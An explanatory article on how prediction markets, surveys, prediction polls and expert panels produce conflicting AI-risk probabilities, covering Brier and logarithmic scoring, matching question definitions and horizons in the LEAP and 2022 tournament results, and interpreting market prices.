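# Choosing between markets, surveys, prediction polls and expert panels when they disagree about AI risk

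## The four ways of pooling judgment, and how forecasts are scored

Governments, AI companies and funders now plan around the probabilities of events that have never happened, such as humans permanently losing control of an AI system. With no past frequencies to use, these probabilities come from pooling people's judgments, and different methods of pooling often produce conflicting estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median domain expert (someone chosen for knowledge of AI) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone chosen for a top record in scored forecasting) put it at 0.38%.

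The two groups' answers to the same question differ by a factor of eight. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, say there is little evidence on which group is likely to be more accurate here. Anyone who has to pick a number, or combine several, needs to know how each was produced and how forecasts are scored.

### The four methods

In the conference talk *Forecasting*, Rothschild (2011) contrasted polls with markets on four points: who is in the sample, what question they answer, how their answers are combined into one number, and what incentive they have. The same points can be used to classify all the methods that produce numbers about AI risk.

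| Method | Who takes part | What each person reports | What earns a reward | What produces one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Self-selected traders | Offers to buy or sell at a price | Profit, in real or play money | The latest trading price |
| Pooled survey | People on a researcher's contact list | A probability or a date, usually once | Usually nothing | A median or mean |
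| Prediction poll | Volunteers, or forecasters with a proven record | A probability, updated as news arrives | A good accuracy score | A formula, often favoring people with good records |
| Structured expert panel | Invited specialists | An estimate with reasons, revised after discussion | Often nothing, sometimes accuracy or good arguments | A median or weighted average of the last round |

The market is the least obvious of these, because nobody in it has to state a probability. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, give the example of a contract that pays $100 if a candidate wins. If it last traded at $60, the price reads as a 60% chance, since $60 is what the contract is worth on average to a buyer who is indifferent to risk. Someone who believes the chance is 75% expects to make $15 on each contract, so they buy, and their buying pushes the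 price up until sellers with the opposite view stop it. The price marks the point where optimists and pessimists meet, which need not be the average opinion. (Some markets replace the human on the other side of the trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price.)

Respondents to a pooled survey face no penalty for careless answers, and the result depends heavily on who is surveyed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. A sample with a larger share of safety researchers would presumably have produced a higher median estimate of risk.

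Prediction polls pool people's probability forecasts and have little to do with opinion polls. The best-documented ones come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine. Forecasters entered probabilities and revised them as often as they liked, and the project scored the forecast standing on each day a question was open. If one person said 40% and another 10%, a simple average would give 25%, while a formula that gives more weight to the first person's better record would give a number closer to 40%. The project's formula also extremized the result, pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. The financial reward was a gift certificate for anyone who made at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy.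 Accurate forecasters earned a place on the leaderboard, and the top 2% each season were invited to become superforecasters.

On a set schedule, members of a structured expert panel make estimates, explain their reasons, read or hear the reasons of others, and estimate again. Real exercises often combine methods. The 2022 tournament had four stages of discussion like a panel, rewarded accuracy like a prediction poll, and reported medians like a survey. Experts and superforecasters went through the same procedure, so the gap between their extinction estimates, 3% and 0.38%, has more to do with who took part than with how the tournament collected, rewarded or combined their answers.

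### Opinion polls and surveys of expectations

When people say that markets beat polls, they usually mean opinion polls, which ask voters how they intend to vote and produce a vote share. A market produces a probability of winning, so the two numbers can be far apart without conflicting. Suppose a poll gives a candidate 52% of the two-party vote, and polls of this kind typically miss by 2 points (one standard deviation). The candidate is then one standard deviation above 50%, which implies an 84% chance of winning, so a market price of 84 cents would be consistent with the poll. If such polls typically miss by 4 points, the same 52% implies a 69% chance.

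A survey of expectations asks voters who will win. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, used a long-running American academic survey that asked the same respondents whom they thought they would vote for and which candidate they thought would carry their state. Across 345 state races between 1952 and 2008, the majority answer to the expectation question matched the winner 279 times, and the majority answer to the intention question 239 times. They explain this by voters' knowledge of the people around them, which led voters to answer as if each had polled twenty friends. An analysis on the LSE blog (2014) found that surveys of expectations also forecast better than prediction markets over the last 100 days of seven presidential campaigns. Rothschild and Wolfers suspect that much of the market's advantage over opinion polls comes from asking about the outcome, which a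 pollster can also do.

Even a survey of expectations measures how many people expect an outcome, not how likely they think it is. In 2004, 67.9% of respondents expected George W. Bush to be re-elected. If every respondent had given him a 55% chance, the figure would have been 100%. Similarly, if 60% of the public expects AI to do serious harm, that does not mean the chance of serious harm is 60%. To get a probability, the researcher has to ask each person for one.

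### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the gap between the forecast and the outcome for every possible answer, squared it, added up the squares, and averaged over questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-o_{ij})^2$$

Here N is the number of questions, r is the number of possible answers to each, and f is the probability the forecaster gave to an answer. The value of o is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better.

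On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 70% yes implies 30% no. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way. A forecast made with total certainty scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong.

On a yes-or-no question the two squared terms are always equal, so many later authors keep only one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the score as (p − y)², where p is the probability of yes and y is 1 or 0. This version runs from 0 to 1 and halves every number above, to 0.09, 0.49 and 0.25. Confusing the scales is easy and has large consequences, because a score of 0.25 is respectable on the 0-to-2 scale but can be earned on the 0-to-1 scale by always forecasting 50%. When a paper does not give its scale,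 readers can identify it from the score of a 50% forecast.

### Why the score has to reward honesty

A simpler rule, which gives forecasters points equal to the probability they put on whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% earns them 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. An organizer who uses this rule will collect many forecasts of 0% and 100% from people who are less certain than that.

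Under the Brier score the same exaggeration backfires. With a belief of 70%, the honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, and a report of 100% has an expected score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, which is worse. In general, for someone who believes q and reports p, the expected score on the 0 to 2 scale is

$$2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the honest report is the only best choice. Brier was responding to a practical problem, that forecasters often found it easier to study the scoring system than the weather. Honesty is guaranteed to be best only for the average score, so a contestant who cares only about finishing first still has a reason to gamble on extreme numbers.

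The logarithmic score is the other common strictly proper rule. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and as with the Brier score, lower is better. (Some papers drop the minus sign, so that 0 is best and every other score is negative.) Waghmare and Ziegel note that of two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two rules differ most on rare events, such as those in AI risk forecasts. The table scores the forecasts above and the two numbers from the 2022 tournament as if they were answers to an ordinary question that someone could later settle.

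| Forecast | Brier (0 to 2), event happens | Brier (0 to 2), it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3% | 1.88 | 0.0018 | 3.51 | 0.030 |
| 0.38% | 1.98 | 0.00003 | 5.57 | 0.004 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 3% and 0.38% receive nearly the same Brier score. The logarithmic score separates them by two points and gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A claim that one group is more accurate than another is therefore incomplete without the name of the scoring rule.

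### Calibration and discrimination

A single score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Brier's paper includes ten actual rain forecasts, which together scored 0.19 on the 0 to 2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 and been perfectly calibrated, since the events they called 30% likely happened 30% of the time. But their forecasts would have had no discrimination, because they were the same for wet days and dry days, so they would have been useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

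A timid forecaster might instead say 60% on each of the three wet occasions and 40% on each of the seven dry ones. These forecasts discriminate perfectly but are poorly calibrated, because the "60%" events happened every time. They score 0.32, which is better than the score for always saying 30%, even though that forecast is calibrated. Anyone who has seen enough of the timid forecaster's record can also easily correct for the timidity by reading 60% as something close to 100%, whereas no such correction is possible for someone who always says 30%.

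The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were to begin with. Atanasov and colleagues split prediction-poll scores on 136 geopolitical questions this way and found that superforecasters and ordinary forecasters had almost the same calibration error (0.009 and 0.008). The superforecasters' whole advantage came from better discrimination (0.44 against 0.37). The third term depends only on the questions, so Brier scores cannot rank forecasters who answered different sets, since one set may have been easier.

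### How many questions it takes

Suppose a market stands at 70% and a survey median at 60%, and the event happens. The market gets the better score, 0.18 against the survey's 0.32. But when an event happens, the higher forecast always scores better, even if it was further from the true chance. If the true chance was 60%, the survey was exactly right, yet it would still score worse than the market six times out of ten.

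Over many such questions, the survey slowly pulls ahead. On any one question it either loses 0.14 or gains 0.26, and its average gain is 0.02 per question. After 100 independent questions, there is still about an 18% chance that the survey is not ahead. A study would need around 750 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Real comparisons find gaps of this size. Dana and colleagues had the same people trade in a market and state their beliefs on 113 questions. The market prices scored 0.227 and the pooled beliefs 0.210, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the effect size they report, a study would need roughly 400 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Atanasov and colleagues found a similar gap of 0.015 between markets and prediction polls on their 136 questions, which was also not significant. On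 the same questions, the gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters was 0.045, three times as large and clearly significant. By mid-2025 the 2022 tournament had 38 settled questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no significant difference in accuracy between its expert and superforecaster groups, though so few questions could reveal only a large difference.

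Published rules of thumb for how many questions forecasters should answer vary widely because finer distinctions require more questions. Pavel Atanasov, in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, found that about twenty questions per person were enough to start giving better forecasters more weight in a crowd. *The forecasting proficiency test* says that separating skill from lucky guesses takes on the order of 100. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* calls for more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

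All these figures more or less assume that the questions are independent. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* warns that correlated questions shrink the effective sample, and AI questions are strongly correlated. A year of fast progress settles a dozen benchmark questions in the same direction, so anyone who expected fast progress does well on all of them.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge by their outcomes. If one group always says 3% and another always says 0.38% on a series of independent yes-or-no questions, each "no" shifts the odds toward the lower group by less than 3%. If the true rate were 3%, it would take 99 straight "no" outcomes before the chance of such a run fell below one in twenty.

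## Checking that the numbers answer the same question

When two published numbers about AI risk differ, the people behind them may disagree, or they may have answered different questions. It makes sense to find out which before comparing their track records, by writing down six things for each number: the event, the threshold at which it counts, the time horizon, any condition, the date people answered, and whether the figure is a median or a mean.

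The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is useful for practice because several groups answer the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 as a three-year series of monthly surveys. Its participants are more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title in the original geopolitical tournament, and the rest earned it through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open.

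### Event and threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's Wave 9 survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

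Experts were more worried than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but here superforecasters are more worried, so nobody can correct an expert forecast by assuming that superforecasters would always give a lower one. One possible reason for the reversal is that a harm event of this size resembles things that already happen. Panelists mostly expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The word "or" in the question also makes it easier to satisfy than the $100 billion threshold alone would be, since an accident that killed 50 people would count even if it cost very little.

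Wave 9 also had a question about a far larger event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the experts' median with rapid progress is 15% by 2100, so quoting that figure as AI risk would include disasters that have nothing to do with AI.

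The threshold for "catastrophe" varies between studies. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. These could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The $100 billion threshold matches the one for LEAP's harm event, to which experts gave a 62% chance, but is far below LEAP's threshold for catastrophe.

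Small differences in the definition can matter just as much. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not settle the question, though many people would call it a restriction on AI models, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

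The table lists some of the numbers so far and adds one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had 135 forecasters in January 2025.

| Who answered | Event | Horizon | Condition | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event, 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | None | Mid-2026 | Median 62% |
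| Metaculus forecasters | AI malfunction, 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | None | January 2025 | Median 75%, mean 64% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 2100 | Slow progress | Mid-2026 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 2100 | Rapid progress | Mid-2026 | Median 10% |
| 2022 tournament experts | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 2022 | Median 3% |

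The first two rows seem to roughly agree, and the Metaculus mean is almost the same as the LEAP median, but they differ in every column except the condition.

### Converting to the same horizon

The 62% runs to 2050, so someone planning for the next decade needs to convert it. LEAP panelists also said when they would expect the event if it happens. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. The experts' chance of a harm event by 2035 is therefore

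$$0.62 \times 0.50 = 0.31$$

For superforecasters the same sum gives 35%.

Most forecasts come without any information about timing, and the usual fallback is to assume the same risk every year. From the survey to the end of 2050 is about 24.5 years, and a yearly risk of 3.9% adds up to 62% over that period. Over the 9.5 years to the end of 2035 it adds up to

$$1-(1-0.62)^{9.5/24.5} \approx 0.31$$

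This is almost exactly what the panel's own timing implies. A common shortcut, scaling the risk in proportion to time, gives 62% × 9.5/24.5, or 24%. That is too low because, when the yearly risk is constant, the first event is more likely to come early than late.

For 2031, the panel's timing gives 62% × 25%, or about 16%. The constant-risk formula gives 16% if "by 2031" means the start of that year and 20% if it means the end, so the ambiguity of "by" can change a near-term forecast by several points.

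The multiplication assumes that the timing answers cover only events before 2050. If some panelists were also thinking of later events, 31% is too low. The product of the two medians may also differ from the median of the panelists' individual products. An analyst with the individual answers could avoid this second problem by multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median.

A constant yearly risk fits the catastrophe estimates less well. The experts gave a 10% chance by 2100 under rapid progress. A constant rate would imply 3.4% by 2050, but they said 5%, so they expect the yearly risk to be higher before 2050 than after. When a panel has given figures for several dates, using them is better than deriving the earlier ones from the last.

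Metaculus forecasters gave 75% for the period to the end of 2031, and the matching LEAP figure is about 16%. The two forecasts had seemed to agree, but they differ by nearly a factor of five. Some of the gap must come from the damage threshold, which is a hundred times lower on Metaculus. But the Metaculus question also requires twice as many deaths, and it requires a malfunction, which may rule out the cyberattacks that LEAP panelists had in mind. No formula converts one threshold into another, so the two numbers should be kept separate until somebody asks both groups the same question.

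### Removing a condition

A forecast that holds only if AI progress is rapid cannot go next to one with no condition. To turn scenario forecasts into a single number, multiply the risk in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and add up the results:

$$P = w_{\text{slow}}\,p_{\text{slow}} + w_{\text{moderate}}\,p_{\text{moderate}} + w_{\text{rapid}}\,p_{\text{rapid}}$$

The p's are the risks and the w's are the scenario weights, which have to sum to 1.

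In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average LEAP expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress by 2030, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected weights for similar scenarios from 69 economists, who thought rapid progress less likely than the LEAP experts did. Wave 9's headline results don't include a risk figure for moderate progress, so the table uses an assumed 2%.

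| Scenario | Catastrophe risk by 2050 | LEAP experts' weight | Economists' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 28% | 38.6% |
| Moderate | 2% (assumed) | 49% | 47.4% |
| Rapid | 5% | 23% | 14.0% |
| **Rebuilt risk** | | **2.4%** | **2.0%** |

The rebuilt number is close to a published estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the Wave 9 experts put the risk at 2% by 2050, without assuming a particular scenario. But the rebuilt number depends on the risk assumed under moderate progress. As that risk varies between the slow-progress and rapid-progress figures, the total ranges from 1.9% to 3.9%.

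Swapping one group's weights for the other's moves the total by only 0.4 points, and even someone certain of rapid progress would arrive at only 5%. Weights therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the experts' 2% and the figure the institute contrasts it with, a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Even if Amodei is certain that progress will be rapid, his figure is still five times the panel's 5%. The difference in events makes the gap larger, because the panel's figure covers any catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, which includes extinction, and most such catastrophes would leave survivors. Most of the gap must therefore come from what Amodei expects highly capable AI to do, or from his picturing AI well beyond LEAP's rapid scenario, or from his using a less exact time horizon.

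### How a predicted vote became a probability

The LEAP weights in that table are based on panelists' estimates of what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of the three scenarios as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The panelists did not give probabilities for the scenarios themselves, but the institute said in its report and online announcement that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

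Yarrow Bouchard (2025) found the mistake in the survey report and described it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The post, published in November, began with a different complaint, that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress and so might anchor people's answers. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought that scenario had already arrived. The author agreed to add the qualifier "best matching" to the report but defended calling the results probabilities.

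On 20 November Bouchard added the more serious point that an expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer, "30%", as an expert who is 99% sure of it. Reading that answer as the probability of the slow scenario is the same mistake as reading a candidate's predicted vote share as the chance of winning.

A forecaster's prediction of the panel's vote can be far from their own probability of the event, as a made-up example shows. Anna thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say so if it doesn't. Her average expected vote is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23%. Ben thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and expects votes of 75% and 10% in the two cases, so his average is also 23%. If the institute scores them on squared error, 23% is the best answer for both, although Ben thinks rapid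 progress is four times as likely as Anna does.

A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, raised this argument with the institute, and by 2 December it had changed the report and the announcement. The institute now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It asked about panelists' choices because nobody can say objectively which scenario came true. The organizers can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions of them. However, nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written and how many gave their own probability instead.

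The economists' weights share this weakness, since Karger and colleagues also had people judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose. The rebuilt 2.4% and 2.0% are therefore rough. A survey could avoid the problem by first asking people for their own probability, then asking separately how they think the panel would vote.

### Answer formats and very small probabilities

People can understand an event and still give very different probabilities for it depending on the format in which they answer. Bouchard's post cites a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

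The examples may partly explain the difference, since a list of very unlikely events encourages very small answers. A percentage scale may have the opposite effect, because 1% feels like a small number and few people think to write 0.001%. The result leaves little reason to trust either median, and it does not show which format is more accurate.

Experts may be less easily swayed. Commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that introduced the 2022 tournament's report, an institute employee said the team had not expected such a large effect. The employee guessed, plausibly, that the effect was weaker in the tournament itself, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's post about follow-up work, describes a more general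 problem. People tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. LEAP's figure of 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 is low enough that this tendency could affect it.

Forecasts of dates also depend on how the question is worded. A researcher can ask for the chance of an event by a given year, or for the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the AI researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) did not treat them as equivalent, and the earlier literature gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate. Bouchard also points to a later survey in which the median date for AI matching humans moved by 69 years when the wording changed from all tasks to all occupations. The LEAP author replied that tasks and occupations may not be the same thing, in which case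 the dates differ partly because the questions describe different events.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests presenting numbers below 1% as frequencies with a common denominator. LEAP's 2030 figures become 8 in 10,000 with slow progress and 100 in 10,000 with rapid progress. If they were written as 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 100, some readers might mistake the larger denominator for the larger risk. A common denominator makes the numbers easier to read, but it cannot correct answers that the survey's format has already distorted.

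### Disagreeing about AI or about its effects

Once the questions match, any remaining gap is a real disagreement. It may be about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do to the world. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ mainly because people disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this on forecasts they collected between October 2025 and February 2026, and reached the opposite conclusion.

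Each participant gave low, middle and high forecasts for outcomes such as GDP growth, both unconditionally and assuming rapid AI progress, and assigned weights to the scenarios. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance by source. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance was each person's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and 0.3% came from differences in their scenario weights.

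The last figure is so small because economists' median growth forecasts differed by only 1.3 points between scenarios, from 2.0% a year with slow progress to 3.3% with rapid progress. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7% and 20%. Shifting those 13 points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points. Growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself varied more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%. Disagreement about effects grows over longer horizons. It accounted for 39.7% of the variance in forecasts of the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, while disagreement about capabilities accounted for 0.2%.

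The scenarios are broad, which weakens the result somewhat. "Rapid progress" covers research, coding and robotics together, so two people who accept the label may picture quite different machines. The method would then count a disagreement about capabilities as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the written explanations mostly described similar departures from the scenario, with faster cognitive progress and slower robots. They also concede that their sample may leave out the people with the most extreme views on AI progress, who often make the most startling forecasts. Still, among economists like these, most of the disagreement about growth would remain even if they agreed perfectly on future AI capabilities.

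### Checklist

| Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Event | One news story would settle one question and leave the other open |
| Threshold | Both forecasts use a word like "catastrophe", but a $100 billion loss with no deaths counts in only one |
| Horizon | The gap changes a lot when both numbers run to the same year |
| Condition | Someone quotes the 10% without saying "if progress is rapid" |
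| Date asked | A major model release or incident falls between the two surveys |
| Summary statistic | One figure is a mean and the other a median, and the two differ widely within a single group |
| Question wording | Turning the headline back into a question gives a different question from the one people answered |
| Answer format | One group answered in percentages and the other in odds, and the probabilities are below about 1% |

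## Reading a market price as a probability

In early November 2026, the betting exchange Polymarket showed a 66% chance that the AI company Anthropic would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it first sold shares to the public, but nobody could trade at 66 cents. The contract's page, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, offered Yes contracts, which pay $1 if the valuation falls in that range, for 68.3 cents. No contracts, which pay $1 if it doesn't, cost 37.3 cents. Buying one of each would have cost $1.056 and guaranteed a payout of $1.

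### Order books and automated dealers

Polymarket and Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, run continuous double auctions. Traders post offers to buy and sell, and a trade happens whenever a buy offer matches a sell offer. The bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and the ask is the lowest price anyone will accept.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains that Yes and No orders share one book on both exchanges. Someone who offers 60 cents for a Yes contract can trade with someone who offers 40 cents for a No contract, because together they put up the $1 that one of them will collect. So an offer to sell No at 37.3 cents is also a bid of 62.7 cents for Yes. The bid and ask on the Anthropic contract were 62.7 and 68.3 cents, and the 66% was their midpoint, 65.5, rounded up. Polymarket uses this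 midpoint as its price, while Kalshi uses the last trade, which may be days old in a quiet market.

An auction only works if two people want to trade at about the same time. The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule for markets where that seldom happens. It sets how far an automated market maker, or dealer, raises its price as people buy. The Good Judgment Project used this design with play-money contracts that paid $100, and Atanasov and colleagues give the dealer's price formula:

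$$\text{price}_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}} \times \$100$$

The q's are the numbers of Yes and No contracts the dealer has sold, and b is the liquidity parameter, which the project set at 250. In a new market both q's are zero and the price is $50. If someone buys 100 Yes contracts, the top of the fraction becomes e^(100/250), or 1.492, and the price rises to 1.492/2.492 × $100, or $59.87. The price climbs during the purchase, so the buyer pays an average of about $55 a contract. The buyer makes about $4,500 if the event happens and loses about $5,500 if it doesn't.

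A trader who believes the chance is 60% does best by buying until the price reaches $60. If the event happens, their profit is 100b times ln(new price/old price). This is another form of the logarithmic score from the first section, because the dealer pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast and charges them for making it worse.

A larger b makes the price harder to move but exposes the dealer to larger losses. When b is 250, the most the dealer can lose on a yes-or-no question is 100b × ln 2, or about $17,300. A Good Judgment trader who spent all of the $10,000 starting stake on a new question could push the price from $50 to about $66. When the project ran both designs side by side, the dealer's prices were more accurate than the auction's, especially on questions with few traders.

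### Whose belief the price represents

According to the marginal-trader hypothesis, a market price can be accurate even when most traders are biased, provided that a few well-funded traders profit from the others' mistakes and correct the price in doing so. Economists proposed this in 1992 to explain how the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, got accurate prices from a narrow group of traders.

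*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examined trading data that Kalshi supplied from the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of their home zip codes. Overall, most of the money came from Democratic areas but 60% of it went to Republican positions, so the price was clearly not a poll of the traders' politics.

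That is good evidence that heavy traders can set their preferences aside, but weaker evidence that they would price AI risk well. Election traders can study polls and past results, and they learn within weeks whether they were right. Nobody has a comparable record of profiting from other people's mistakes about AI catastrophes.

Even if no trader is biased, the price can be far from their average belief, a point the economist Charles Manski made in 2006. Suppose traders have equal budgets, don't mind risk, and spend everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 30 cents, a dollar buys 3.33 Yes contracts or 1.43 No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the two sides balance only if 30% of the money is on Yes.

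A price of 30 cents therefore means that 30% of these traders think the chance is above 30%, and the other 70% think it is below. If the first group puts the chance at 31% and the second at zero, the average estimate is about 9%. If the first group puts it at 100% and the second at 29%, the average is about 50%. At a price of 3 cents, the average could be anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%, which includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament.

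The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders dislike risk and don't bet everything they have. Under one standard model of such traders, the price equals their average belief, weighted by budget. If one trader with $9,000 puts the probability at 20% and nine traders with $1,000 each put it at 60%, the price is 40 cents, although their unweighted average belief is 56%. This reading is more realistic, and Crane and Strumpf adopt it, but the traders with the largest budgets still have the most influence on the price.

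### Long-dated contracts

A trader who holds a contract until it settles gives up whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, settlement is five years away, and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A dollar in bonds grows to about $1.217 (1.04⁵) by then. A Yes contract will be worth 10 cents on average, so it beats the bonds only if it costs less than 10/1.217, or 8.2 cents. A No contract will be worth 90 cents on average, so it beats the bonds only if it costs less than 74 cents, when the Yes price is above 26 cents. At any Yes price between about 8 and 26 cents, a trader who knows the true chance does better by buying bonds.

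The range is lopsided because betting against an unlikely event ties up far more money than betting on it. When an event with a 10% chance trades at 20 cents, traders who know the price is too high would have to lock up 80 cents for five years to earn 10 cents on average.

Someone reading a price needs the calculation in reverse. If a dollar in bonds grows to G by settlement, a price p is consistent with any true chance between

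$$1-(1-p)\,G \quad\text{and}\quad p\,G$$

For a five-year contract at 10 cents, the first formula gives a negative number, so the true chance could be anything from zero to 12%. Any five-year price below about 18 cents is consistent with a true chance of zero. A low price on a distant event is therefore evidence that the chance isn't much higher than the price, but not that it is at least that high.

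These ranges assume that traders hold to settlement. A trader who expects others to change their minds next month can buy now and sell then, which keeps some informed traders in the market. Play money doesn't solve the problem. Traders on a play-money site such as Manifold give up no bond interest, but they can't use currency tied up for five years on questions that settle next week.

The best evidence from real markets comes from Page and Clemen, who in 2013 analyzed more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a betting exchange. By Maresca's account, contracts more than 100 days from settlement were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20 and 80 cents. These prices were too close to 50%, so contracts on unlikely events were overpriced and those on likely events underpriced, a pattern known as the favorite-longshot bias. Prices closer to settlement were reasonably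 well calibrated. Traders also know less about distant events, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from having money tied up until settlement.

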